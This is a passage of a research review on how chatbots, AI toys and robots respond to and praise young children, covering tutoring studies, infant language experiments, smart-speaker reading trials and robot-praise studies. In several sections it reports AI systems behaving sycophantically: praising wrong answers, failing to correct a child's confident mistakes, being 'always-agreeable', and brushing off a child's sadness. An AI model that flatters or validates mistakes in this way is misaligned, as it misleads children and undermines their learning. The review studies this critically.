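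In Arvin's *Check My Work?* (2025), chatbots' responses changed when a simulated student merely mentioned an answer, without arguing for it. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, was up to 15 percentage points more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer, and up to 15 points less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. Larger models were affected less. Arvin points out that this effect would help the students who already know most and hold back those who know least.

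AI tutors can also praise an answer before correcting it. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, describes comments that open with "Good work" on a wrong answer and then ask for what is missing. The paper says this could be encouragement but might distract from the correction. Among students who gave the same wrong answer, only some received a detailed explanation.

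### Tests closer to children

The tutoring studies used scripted students or exam answers, and none involved young children. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) came closer in *TD-DPO*, starting from real Chinese-language therapy conversations between clinicians and autistic children. They replaced the child's last remark with one written by GPT-4.1. In 91 of the test conversations, the new remark was a confident mistake, such as "Apples are blue", and in another 91 it was an evasion, such as asking for sweets. Several general chatbots then replied as the clinician.

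After a child made a mistake, GPT-4o gave an unacceptable reply 63% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%. Lai and colleagues observed that these replies often praised the child or sympathised with the wrong answer, though they did not count how often.

The standard was strict because it came from a form of therapy in which clinicians avoid rewarding any wrong answer. Even "It's okay" counted as a failure if no correction followed, though many parents would consider that remark harmless. The models are also older, and a machine wrote the mistakes. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a chatbot will correct a child just because the mistake is obvious. Further training helped a great deal. After Lai and colleagues trained a small model on 912 pairs of better and worse replies, it failed on only 10% of the mistakes, although they had produced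 the training and test examples in the same way.

Evidence about products made for children is less precise. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), adult researchers talked to three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, through accounts set up for children aged 6 to 13. They criticised the toys for being "always-agreeable", but also found that many objected to obvious stereotypes with replies such as "That's not true". They did not report how often the toys praised the testers or accepted their mistakes. According to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025), Common Sense Media had earlier studied sycophancy in companion apps and described Character.AI's companions as "programmed to please". Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results* that models failed nearly half of the child-safety scenarios on average, but this figure combines 25 kinds of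 risk and is not specific to praise.

Educational products are often built on general models. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, names Khanmigo and MagicSchool as examples. Such products may overpraise because the underlying models do, but tests of general chatbots can't show how much they praise, since a system prompt alone can cut flattery by more than half. To measure that, researchers would have to give the finished products good and poor work by real children and compare the replies.

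## Responsive conversation with adults and with machines

A reply can help a child learn without telling her how well she has done. When the teacher read the seven-year-old's story and asked, "Who won?", the girl was still thinking about the fight and had to make up an ending to answer. Psychologists have mostly studied replies like this with younger children, including babies who cannot yet talk and preschoolers listening to a story.

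Prompt replies probably help because they make connections easier to notice. A baby who says "ba" and immediately hears "ba-ba" can compare the two sounds, but a minute later she may be paying attention to something else. Relevant replies also concern something already on a child's mind, so she does not have to figure out what the adult is talking about.

### Babies and live speakers

In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade tested the importance of timing with babies who were nine and a half months old. Some mothers spoke as soon as their baby babbled. Others spoke on a schedule taken from another mother and baby, so their speech was unrelated to what their own baby was doing.

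The babies who got prompt responses quickly changed their babbling to follow sound patterns in their mothers' speech, and the others did not. They used the patterns with sounds of their own, so they weren't simply copying. The other babies' mothers responded on a borrowed schedule, so hearing a mother talk, regardless of timing, was not enough to produce the change. But Goldstein and Schwade measured an immediate change in babbling, so their results don't show whether these babies learned to talk earlier. The mothers also didn't have to judge the babbling, so this is evidence for contingent replies rather than contingent evaluation.

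*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) compared live speakers with recordings. Between 6 and 12 months, babies get worse at hearing differences between speech sounds that their own language does not use. The researchers invited 32 American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes to twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, and 21 completed the study. Adults read to the babies and played with them, speaking Mandarin to half and English to the rest.

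In the test, a Mandarin syllable played repeatedly and sometimes changed to a similar one that English lacks. A baby who turned her head at the change saw a mechanical toy move. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%; guessing would have given 50%. After roughly five hours of Mandarin, the American babies did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

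Another 32 babies, 28 of whom finished, had the same number of sessions with professionally made DVDs of the same speakers. Half got both picture and sound, and the rest got sound alone. Neither group did reliably better than the babies who had heard only English, even though the DVD groups heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables on average, compared with 33,000 for the live group.

The English group's results show that visiting a laboratory and playing with a friendly adult did not sharpen the babies' hearing in general. The results from the recordings show that hearing more Mandarin was not enough on its own. But a person in the room differs from a DVD in many ways besides responding. For example, observers rated the babies' attention at 3.5 out of 5 with the live speaker, 2.8 with the DVD with pictures and 1.5 with sound alone. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that a live speaker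 helps than that her replies do.

### Toddlers and video calls

On a video call, a person can respond to a child without being in the room, so researchers can separate the effect of responsiveness from that of physical presence. Roseberry and colleagues (2014) used video calls this way in an experiment with 36 two-year-olds, described in the Society for Research in Child Development's press release *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013).

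*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how an experimenter taught each child four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for an unfamiliar way of turning a toy. She played with some children and used their names, then taught them either in person or over a video call. The remaining children watched a recording of her video call with another child. The researchers tested all the children by showing them two film clips side by side, only one of which contained the right action, and asking, "Where is meeping?"

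Children learned the verbs in person and over the video call, but not from the recording. Those who learned them also recognised the actions when other people performed them. The recording showed a friendly teacher responding to somebody else, so a friendly teacher alone is not enough. The screen was not the obstacle, since children learned over the video call. However, each group had only twelve children, according to I-LABS's *New research highlights importance of live interaction for children*.

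A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught 176 toddlers aged about 24 or 30 months the word "modi". A speaker looked into a bucket that hid one toy and said, "I see a modi!", while another toy sat in a clear container. The children had to work out from her gaze which toy she meant. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child or smiled and talked on a fixed schedule, even if the child had stopped paying attention.

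Both age groups learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room, and the older children also learned it from an unresponsive one. Neither group learned it from the screen, even when the speaker responded. This suggests that responsiveness is not always enough for children to learn a word, and that by 30 months they can sometimes learn without it.

The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Troseth and colleagues set a harder task, gave the children no introductory play with the person on the screen, and collected their data before families commonly used video calls. They also describe an earlier experiment in which 24-month-olds talked and played games with a woman over live video for five minutes. The children then used her directions to find a hidden object about as well as if she had been in the room. Toddlers may first need to learn that the person on this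 particular screen can respond to them.

Troseth and colleagues also suggest that children learn more readily when information seems relevant to them. In another experiment they cite, preschoolers learned a new toy's name if they were told that it came from a shop downtown and was for local children, but not if they were told that it came from a faraway country and was special to children there. Using a child's name or answering her question may similarly show her that the words are worth remembering.

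Older children may need less responsiveness. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* compared a live reader, a video call, and a recording in which the reader acts as if she can hear the child. The children benefited about equally from all three. Much of the benefit for preschoolers may therefore come from being asked a question and given time to answer, even if nobody hears the answer.

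### Conversation at home

Outside the laboratory, researchers count conversational turns, in which a child speaks and an adult answers, or the reverse. In 2018 Gilkerson and colleagues reported on 146 children whose families had recorded whole days at home. Those who had taken more turns at 18 to 24 months had higher language and IQ scores about ten years later, even after the researchers accounted for socioeconomic status. In the same year, Romeo and colleagues studied 36 children aged four to six and found that those who took more turns at home had more activity in a language area of the brain while they listened to stories. The number of words adults spoke to them did not explain the difference.

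These findings fit the experiments, but they are correlations. A talkative child gets more replies because she gives adults more to reply to, and parents who converse a lot may also pass on genes that help with language. The measure is also crude, because the software counts a turn whenever an adult and a child speak within about five seconds of each other, even if the reply is unrelated to what came before. A chatbot could easily add hundreds of such turns to a child's day, but they would not necessarily have the same value as turns with an adult.

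### A smart speaker that asked about bears

The best evidence that a machine's replies can help comes from Ying Xu, now at the Harvard Graduate School of Education, and her colleagues. In *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), they programmed a smart speaker to read aloud a picture book about three bears who break their mother's seashell. The children, aged three to six, had the printed book in front of them. The speaker paused the story nine times for a short exchange.

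1. The program asked a question. Six were easy, such as "What did the bears break?", and three required the child to infer or summarise something, such as how the bears searched for a new shell.
2. It converted the child's speech into text and sorted the answer as right, wrong, "I don't know" or anything else, including silence.
3. It gave feedback that the researchers had written for that kind of answer, and then the story continued.

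The researchers had prepared the program with 20 other children, who sometimes gave unexpected answers. When asked what would happen to the weather, several said it was scary, so the researchers added "scary" to the answers the program recognized. The program's final sorting of answers agreed closely with a person's (0.88, where 1 is perfect).

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 90 children to this program, to an adult who followed the same script, or to an adult who read the story without asking anything. Immediately afterwards, the children took a comprehension test with different questions.

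| Average result | Adult, no questions | Adult, questions | Smart speaker, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 26 | 31 | 33 |
| Story comprehension (0–22) | 9.62 | 11.86 | 11.73 |
| Answers that were correct | – | 52% | 51% |
| Words per answer, easy questions | – | 3.24 | 3.10 |
| Words per answer, harder questions | – | 7.84 | 5.81 |
| Different words per answer, harder questions | – | 6.35 | 4.89 |
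| Relevance of answers (0–2) | – | 1.55 | 1.39 |

Children who answered questions scored about two points higher on comprehension, whether they talked with a person or a machine. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and vocabulary, children who talked with an adult scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than those who talked with the machine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with about 30 children in each group, the study was too small to show that the two are equally good.

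*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and colleagues, 2022) added a group of 27 children who heard the smart speaker read the story without questions, for a total of 117. Conversation raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, and the kind of partner made no reliable difference. Children who talked with the speaker understood the story much better than those who only heard it read, which rules out the possibility that they simply listened harder to an unusual gadget. The other three groups match the 2021 study in size and vocabulary scores, so the two papers appear to share 90 children and should not count as independent confirmation.

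The questions may have helped by keeping children's minds on the story. Children in the conversation groups made more remarks about the bears and fewer about other things, such as wanting a snack. Some of this difference was inevitable, because answers to questions about the story counted as remarks about it.

The feedback also included information that children who only listened did not get. When the bears stopped at an island, for example, the program responded to the child's answer and then explained that the bears expected to find a blue seashell there because an old bear had told them. The experiment shows that the combination of questions, replies and explanations works, but not how much of the benefit came from fitting the replies to the child.

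### Television characters that listen

Characters on children's television have long asked viewers questions and then praised them regardless of their answers. Speech recognition allows a character to respond to what a child says. Xu and colleagues report that one such character, in an animated science video, helped children learn scientific vocabulary. Xu, He and colleagues (2024) found that AI could also improve what children learned about science from television.

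One comparison from this work isolates the effect of responsiveness better than the picture-book experiments do. Some children talked with a character whose replies fitted their answers, and others got generic replies regardless of what they said. Both groups were about equally willing to answer at first, but as the conversation continued, children became more inclined to talk to the responsive character. A child may therefore need several exchanges to notice that a machine's replies don't depend on what the child says.

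Calvert and colleagues (2020) ran three studies in which 217 children, just under five years old on average, played a mathematics game with the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. Children who talked more about mathematics with Dora, and those who felt closer to her, answered faster and more accurately. The conversation may have helped them, or children who were good at the game may have enjoyed talking about it. One of the studies varied whether Dora responded to what the children said. Children did better afterwards on a similar task with real objects if she had responded to them, apparently because they had talked more about the mathematics.

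### Newer trials with chatbots

Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four-group design in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing, averaging nearly six years old. A chatbot that discussed the story helped children understand it and learn new words about as much as a person did. However, the gain in comprehension was greater for children whose language was already better. This is a little disappointing, because the researchers hoped to help children who get few such conversations at home.

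Large language models can hold such conversations without anyone writing every reply in advance. *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* describes a trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Those who read an e-book with a language model understood the story better than those who read with a parent, but the two groups did similarly on vocabulary and retelling. The e-book was designed for this purpose, so the AI's advantage may have come from better-chosen questions rather than from talking to a machine.

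*StoryPal*, another reading partner based on a language model, adapts its questions and help to the child. In one study, 23 children aged four to seven talked to it a good deal. This shows that young children will converse with such a program, but provides little evidence of how much they learn compared with reading with an adult.

### Shorter answers for the machine

The children in the picture-book experiment answered the adult and the smart speaker equally accurately, but they said more to the adult. The difference was largest on the harder questions, where their answers to the adult were about two words longer and used a greater variety of words. They spoke slightly more clearly to the smart speaker, perhaps because they thought it might not understand them.

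In an interview with Children and Screens, an organisation that studies digital media and child development, Xu said that children in several studies put less effort into answering AI. She offered two explanations. Machines lack much of what makes human conversation engaging, such as facial expressions, though they may improve. Children may also try harder for parents and teachers because they want to impress them. Xu added that a child might feel safer sharing an unfinished idea with AI, which could help a girl who isn't sure how her story ends.

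The shorter answers did not visibly harm comprehension of one picture book, but a child who explains how the bears searched for the shell is also practising how to explain things. If she gives a machine shorter explanations every evening for a year, the lost practice might matter, and a test taken straight after one story cannot detect that effect. Xu noted in the interview that research has mostly measured such short-term learning, and that nobody yet knows whether it leads to broader abilities.

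Children also try less often to fix misunderstandings with AI than with people. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found this when they compared children aged four to eight making up stories with a person or with a generative AI program. Misunderstandings were more common with the program, and children often went along with its mistaken replies. If a child says that her dragon is "cross" and the program mistakes the word for "lost", the story may become one about a lost dragon, and she gets no practice in saying, "No, I meant angry."

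### Why a good script does not vouch for a chatbot

The smart speaker succeeded at a narrow task. Adults had picked the book, written questions that directed attention to important parts of the plot, and decided in advance which answers were right. The program then gave different feedback for right and wrong answers. It could not change the subject or treat a wrong answer as a valid opinion.

An open-ended chatbot works under almost the opposite conditions. The child usually chooses the subject, there is no stored right answer, and the chatbot must decide whether to ask, explain, correct or praise. When the seven-year-old said her story was finished, the chatbot could have asked what happened to the knight. Instead it agreed, which gave her no reason to think further about the story.

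In the picture-book experiments, the adult or the speaker asked each child for a favourite colour before the story. When a child said red, the scripted reply was "Great choice! My favorite color is also red." This was a friendly gesture, and harmless enough in a chat about colours. The script handled answers to the story questions differently. If the adult or the speaker had said "Great answer!" to every child and moved on, a child who wrongly thought the bears had broken a plate would have gone on thinking so.

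The newer trials are closer to chatbots at home because they use language models, which can respond to answers that nobody foresaw. But the programs were designed to discuss a particular book, so the results are good evidence for reading partners of that kind and weak evidence for a general assistant or a toy that talks about whatever comes up.

### Talking toys that misread children

Toys are harder to test than reading programs because play is unscripted. For a study published in 2026, University of Cambridge researchers watched a small number of children aged three to five play with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside. When one child told the toy "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested they keep having fun. When another said "I love you", it replied with a stiff reminder about following guidelines. The toy also responded poorly to pretend play, which takes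 up much of a three-year-old's day.

Both replies came promptly, but neither responded to what the child meant. A father who heard "I'm sad" might say, "Oh dear, what happened?", acknowledging the feeling and inviting her to talk about it. The toy's cheerful answer could suggest that her sadness was unimportant, or that the proper response to it is to keep playing. The researchers observed children during play and did not measure any later effect. The study also included too few children, and only one toy, to show how often such mistakes happen. But its participants were real children under five, whereas most tests of chatbots use invented users or adult testers.

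Better speech recognition would prevent some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't identify why a child is sad, or whether she is speaking for herself or for a teddy bear. A parent in the same room often knows both, and can correct the toy if the child doesn't.

Some designs keep the parent in the conversation. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Xu describes a *Sesame Street* character that used AI to read a book with a child and gave prompts to draw the parents into the discussion. She reports that this supported the children's language development and led to richer family conversations.

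## Whether praise from a machine changes children's beliefs and persistence

The effect of praise depends more on what a child thinks of its source than the effect of a question does. A question from a smart speaker can help a child follow a story whatever she thinks of the device, because she does the thinking herself. But "This is a wonderful story" gives her a reason to think well of her own story only if she believes that whoever said it can tell a good story from a poor one. Most children assume that a teacher can, but it is less clear what they assume about a chatbot.

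### Whether children think a chatbot can judge

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) invited 23 American children aged five and six to make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and a final one with both. A researcher then asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do.

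| Average number of abilities credited, out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |

Fluffo's scores came closest to the parents' on knowing, the ability that matters most for praise. But the researchers didn't ask the children whether Fluffo could tell a good story from a bad one, and a listener can understand a story without being able to judge its quality. Only two of the children had used ChatGPT before, and the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a character from the nearby mountains. The scores may therefore reflect a first meeting with an appealing panda character more than how children see a chatbot they use every week.

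Children who thought Fluffo was more human did not talk with it more. All of them took turns with their parents at more than four times the rate than with Fluffo, but only 4 of the 19 who named a favourite session chose the one with just their parent.

Kim and colleagues also measured blood flow at the front of the brain. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who credited it with more ability to see and hear had more activity in a region that people use to think about other minds. When a parent joined in, they had less. Perhaps the parent did some of the interpreting for them. However, the session with both Fluffo and the parent always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and at most 18 children contributed usable recordings.

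Older children also think highly of chatbots' knowledge. Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025), in *Ask Me Anything*, let 63 pupils from first grade and grades six to eight question a chatbot about astronomy, shoes or dinosaurs. The pupils called it "smart" and "knowledgeable", and some tested it with questions they could already answer, such as a seventh grader who asked how big a T. rex was.

That is a sensible way to test facts, but it works for praise only if a child can already judge her own story. She may assume that a chatbot that is right about dinosaurs is also right about stories. Competence seems to matter to children when they choose a teacher. In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), they preferred to learn from a robot that could think and perceive over one with emotional or physical abilities.

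### Knowing that it is a program

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots built on large language models. In eight of the studies, children held two views of the chatbot at once, which Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child might explain that people had programmed it, then ask about its favourite colour or whether it was happy. So a child who says a chatbot is not a person may still take its compliments as if they came from one.

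Warm and encouraging replies were among the features that led children to treat chatbots as human. Praise might therefore make a chatbot seem more like a person, which might in turn make its praise count for more. This can't be confirmed from the review, which sorted researchers' descriptions of what happened and did not compare chatbots that praised with chatbots that did not. Making a chatbot look less human may not stop children from treating it as human, since they also attributed human qualities to chatbots that looked like a tree, an emu or a lagoon.

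A capable chatbot can also make children think less of themselves. Some children in the review compared their work with the AI's speed and accuracy and felt "like an idiot". If a chatbot writes a polished dragon story in four seconds and then calls a girl's own story wonderful, its story and its praise give her conflicting evidence about how well she writes.

The 35 studies give better evidence of what children say to chatbots than of how chatbots affect them. Only three were purely quantitative, and most lasted a single session or a few short ones. Few included children under six, which also weakens the review's conclusions about age. Jayathilake and Ma found no reports of the youngest children recognising a chatbot's limits, but there may have been too few studies of that age group to record the ability.

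### Adults who knew that the praise was empty

An older experiment suggests that praise can work even when people don't trust the judge. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 adults worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their work, yet they felt better than the neutral group, rated their own performance more highly and liked the computer more. They responded much like the adults who received sincere praise.

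Under Bayes' rule, those compliments had no value as evidence. One explanation for their effect is that people react to kind words before considering where they came from. Another is that flattery puts people in a good mood, which makes them judge themselves more generously. Either could apply even to a child who knows that a chatbot praises everyone.

But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could not show that flattery and sincere praise are equally effective. It also measured how people felt immediately afterwards, without testing how they responded to a later failure. Praise that people know is empty may cheer them up for a few minutes but not help them when the next task goes badly.

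More recent and much larger experiments, two of them with over a thousand participants each, tested modern chatbots with adults. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people who discussed political issues with a sycophantic chatbot came away with more extreme attitudes and a higher opinion of themselves. But the chatbots mainly validated people's opinions, so the results concern agreement more than praise.

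### A robot that liked hard puzzles

Two experiments come closest to testing whether praise from a machine changes what children believe about ability. Both used robots with prepared remarks rather than language models.

In *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer*, Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2017) recruited 40 children aged five to nine. Each child took turns at tangram puzzles with Tega, a fluffy robot the size of a teddy bear, and every solved puzzle earned a balloon for a birthday party. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to a Tega that talked as though it had a growth mindset and half to a neutral Tega.

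| | Neutral Tega | Growth-mindset Tega |
|---|---|---|
| When the child solved a puzzle | "Good job" | "You worked hard and succeeded!" |
| When the child failed | "Better luck next time" | "You tried very hard. That's what matters" |
| When Tega failed | "That was difficult" | "Next time I will put more effort" |
| Tega's next puzzle after the child solved one | Same level as the child's | One level harder |
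| Manner | Calm | Excited |

Before and after the game, the children heard ten pairs of statements from two cartoon characters and said which character was more like them. For example, one character might say he liked school because he was good at the work, and the other might say she liked it because she got better at it. These results are from the 33 children who completed both tests.

| Growth-mindset statements chosen, out of 10 | Before | After |
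|---|---|---|
| Neutral Tega (17 children) | 6.94 | 6.59 |
| Growth-mindset Tega (16 children) | 7.63 | 8.06 |

The groups differed reliably afterwards, by about one and a half statements. Nearly half of that gap existed before the children met Tega, though the earlier difference was small enough to be chance. Comparing the change within each child is fairer. That comparison also favoured the growth-mindset robot, but the result was only just significant (p = .045). On average, the growth-mindset group gained less than half a statement and the other group lost about a third of one.

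To test persistence, Park and colleagues gave the children a very hard tangram with no time limit, right after another hard one that was timed. The tablet recorded the time between moves, and the researchers took lengthening gaps as a sign that the child was giving up. They scored the trend from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that the child was slowing down. Children with the neutral robot averaged 0.093 and those with the growth-mindset robot 0.002, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations among 39 children.

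The children with the neutral robot slowed down slightly, and the others, on average, kept the same pace. Pace is a fairly indirect measure of persistence, because a child who stops shuffling pieces at random and starts to think about the shape will also leave longer gaps and so score as less persistent. The growth-mindset robot also kept making remarks such as "you are working hard to solve this puzzle" while the children worked. The result therefore shows how children behaved while a robot encouraged them, but doesn't show that they would persist with the next hard puzzle on their own.

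The experiment also does not isolate the effect of praise. Mueller and Dweck changed one sentence between their groups, whereas Park and colleagues changed nearly everything about the robot's attitude. A child could have copied its taste for difficult puzzles, its cheerful response to its own failures or its excitement. The neutral robot also praised success, saying "Good job." This design suited Park and colleagues' aim, which was to test whether children pick up a mindset from a playmate. It shows that a machine that models effort and praises it can shift some children's answers for at least a few minutes.

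### The same praise with and without a robot

In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands varied who seemed to be speaking to children but kept the words the same. The 44 children, aged six to ten, used a learning computer in their classrooms. They experimented with a balance scale for six or seven weeks, then raced balls down ramps for eight to ten weeks. A synthetic voice in their headphones gave instructions and praised their effort, for example with "I see you tried your best!"

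For 20 of the children, a small humanoid robot called Zeno appeared to speak, moving its lips to the words, looking at the child and smiling. The other 24 heard the same voice and remarks without a robot. Another 17 children, at a different school, used the computer with neither the robot nor the praise. Before and after, the children rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that people can become smarter.

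| Agreement that ability can grow | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Praise with a robot | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Same praise, no robot | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| No praise, no robot (another school) | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The rise was statistically significant in the robot group but not in the group without a robot. When the researchers compared the two rises directly, using a test of the interaction, they found no significant difference. The study therefore doesn't show that the robot caused a larger rise. In groups this small, the same true effect could produce a significant rise in one and not in the other. Agreement that ability is fixed did not differ reliably between the groups either.

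Each condition was also a single classroom, at one of two sites of the same Montessori school. If the teacher at one site had talked a lot about learning from mistakes that winter, the children's answers there would have changed with or without Zeno. The researchers spoke to the teachers and found no sign of major differences, which is somewhat reassuring. But because only one classroom had the robot, no analysis can separate the robot's effect from the classroom's.

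The children chose when to use the computer. The three classes started 455 sessions, or about seven for each child who completed both questionnaires, and most sessions took around ten minutes. Over the months of the study, children therefore spent little more than an hour at the computer on average. That makes a large change in their beliefs less likely and the rise of 0.4 in the robot group harder to explain by praise alone.

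Some of the feedback was advice, such as telling a child who found a task easy and then chose an even easier one that she could learn more from a harder one. Children who heard this repeatedly may have learned which answers the computer approved of, and the questionnaire could not distinguish that from a real change in belief. It also measured only what children said about ability, and the researchers did not report whether they kept going longer when a task was hard.

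Both main groups received praise, so the study mostly tests whether a robot adds anything to it. The comparison with the third school comes closer to testing the praise itself, but it is weak evidence because that school used a different teaching method and its children had the highest scores at the start.

### Praise on a timer

*Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine's praise with no praise. The researchers gave 58 toddlers aged 18 to 24 months a stacking toy whose discs would not fit because a sponge or a rubber band was in the way. For two minutes, either an adult or CommU, a robot about 30 centimetres tall, praised the toddler every ten seconds with lines such as "keep it up" and "you're working hard". For another two minutes, the same partner watched without praising.

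| Average time spent trying, out of 120 seconds | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 26 | 32 |
| Adult | 21 | 25 |

With the robot and adult results combined, praise led children to keep trying for about 5 seconds longer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 10.0). The effect of praise did not differ reliably between the robot and the adult. But the estimate for the robot alone was 6 seconds, with an interval from −0.6 to 13.0, so we can't rule out from this experiment that the robot's praise had no effect.

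CommU gave praise on a timed schedule, so a toddler who had wandered off from the toy was also told that she was working hard. An 18-month-old probably didn't consider whether CommU was a good judge of effort. Each line included the child's name, and hearing it may simply have drawn her back to the toy. A neutral remark with her name in it might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test one. An earlier study of parents found that toddlers persisted most when praise came while they were engaged with the task, which suggests that timing could matter even at this age.

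Ishibashi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which children aged four to six spent longer learning English when two robots praised them than when one did. In *Two is better than one* (2020), people retained a motor skill better the next day when two artificial agents praised them than when one agent gave the same amount of praise. A second robot repeating the first should add little information, so some of the effect of machine praise may come from feeling that one has an audience.

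The results for learning are less promising with older children. In *The Effects of Feedback on Children's Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, de Haas, Vogt and Krahmer (2020) had a robot teach 18 English animal names to 72 five-year-olds over three sessions, giving each child a different kind of feedback in each session.

- In one session, the robot varied its praise, named the animal the child had picked and gave another try after a mistake.
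- In another, it said only "Well done!" or "Too bad."
- In the remaining session, it did not comment on the answers.

The children tended to be more engaged with varied feedback than with either of the other kinds, but they learned the same number of words with all three. Unlike CommU's praise, this feedback depended on whether the answer was right. The extra engagement is still hard to credit to praise, because the varied version also gave children more information and a second attempt. The words were also simple, and de Haas and colleagues suggest that feedback could matter more with harder material.

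### Help that children mistake for ability

Pupils can overestimate how much they have learned even without praise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested chatbot help with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics lessons, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or computers. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and the rest with a GPT-4 tutor given teachers' instructions to offer hints instead of answers.

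| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Practice grades | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam grades without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| How pupils thought they had done | As much learned | Better |

The last row comes from *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but thought they had learned as much as anyone. The tutor had safeguards that prevented this harm, but its users still thought they had done better than the others when they had only matched them.

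According to Dolan, most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. Current models would do far better at school mathematics, so pupils would copy more correct answers, but they would still miss the practice. The pupils probably felt that their success during practice was their own, so they had reason to think well of their ability, and no exam had yet contradicted that.

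In this experiment, Bastani and colleagues gave one group answers and another hints. They did not vary how warmly the chatbot spoke, so the experiment can't show that a pupil who hears "Great work!" learns less. It does show that the help a chatbot gives can distort pupils' self-assessment, which a study of praise would have to control for.

The same is true of the best evidence on persistence, which comes from adults. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then were given three more to solve alone. They could skip any problem without losing money, so skipping is a fairly direct sign of giving up.

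In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and people who had not used it skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying. When the researchers fixed this with a test beforehand, the AI group still solved fewer problems (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping shrank to 10% against 7%, which chance could explain. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13%, and those who said they had asked for hints skipped 5%. But they had chosen how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this.

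Liu and colleagues think that people who get instant answers come to expect them and lose patience with problems that take time. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that pupils use AI to skip the work that leads to learning. A child at home often gets help and praise in the same reply. A chatbot might write the ending of her dragon story and call the story brilliant. If she gave up on a story of her own a week later, nobody could say whether the help or the praise was to blame.

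### The trial that nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have varied how a language model praises children and measured the effect on their beliefs or persistence. The robots followed fixed scripts, the experiments on help did not vary praise, and most studies of children with chatbots had no comparison group. Such a trial would not be technically difficult, since a few lines in a system prompt can change how much a chatbot praises.

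The main design problem is to separate the amount of praise from its link to quality. A chatbot that praises only good stories also praises less often than one that praises everything, so simply comparing the two would not show which difference caused an effect. Goldstein and Schwade solved a similar problem with babies by having some mothers speak on another mother's schedule. A chatbot could similarly praise some children on the schedule of praise another child received for good stories.

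| Group | When the chatbot praises a story |
|---|---|
| Questions only | Never, though it asks about the story in a friendly way |
| Matched praise | When the story is good for a child of that age |
| Borrowed praise | When a paired child in the matched group got praise |
| Constant praise | Every time |

Children in the matched and borrowed groups would hear the same number of compliments, all about characters in their own stories, but the compliments would depend on the quality of the stories only in the matched group. If both groups persisted longer than the children who got only questions, approval itself would seem to help. If only the matched group became better at judging its own stories, the link between praise and quality would explain the improvement. The constant group would show what happens when a chatbot approves of everything.

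The trial could run as follows.

1. Researchers ask each child whether the chatbot can tell a good story from a poor one. This is the question that Kim and colleagues' interview left out.
2. The child writes several short stories over a few weeks. The chatbot gives no hints and writes none of the text, so that help can't be mistaken for praise.
3. The child rates each story, and teachers who don't know her group rate it too. The gap between the ratings shows how well she judges her own work.
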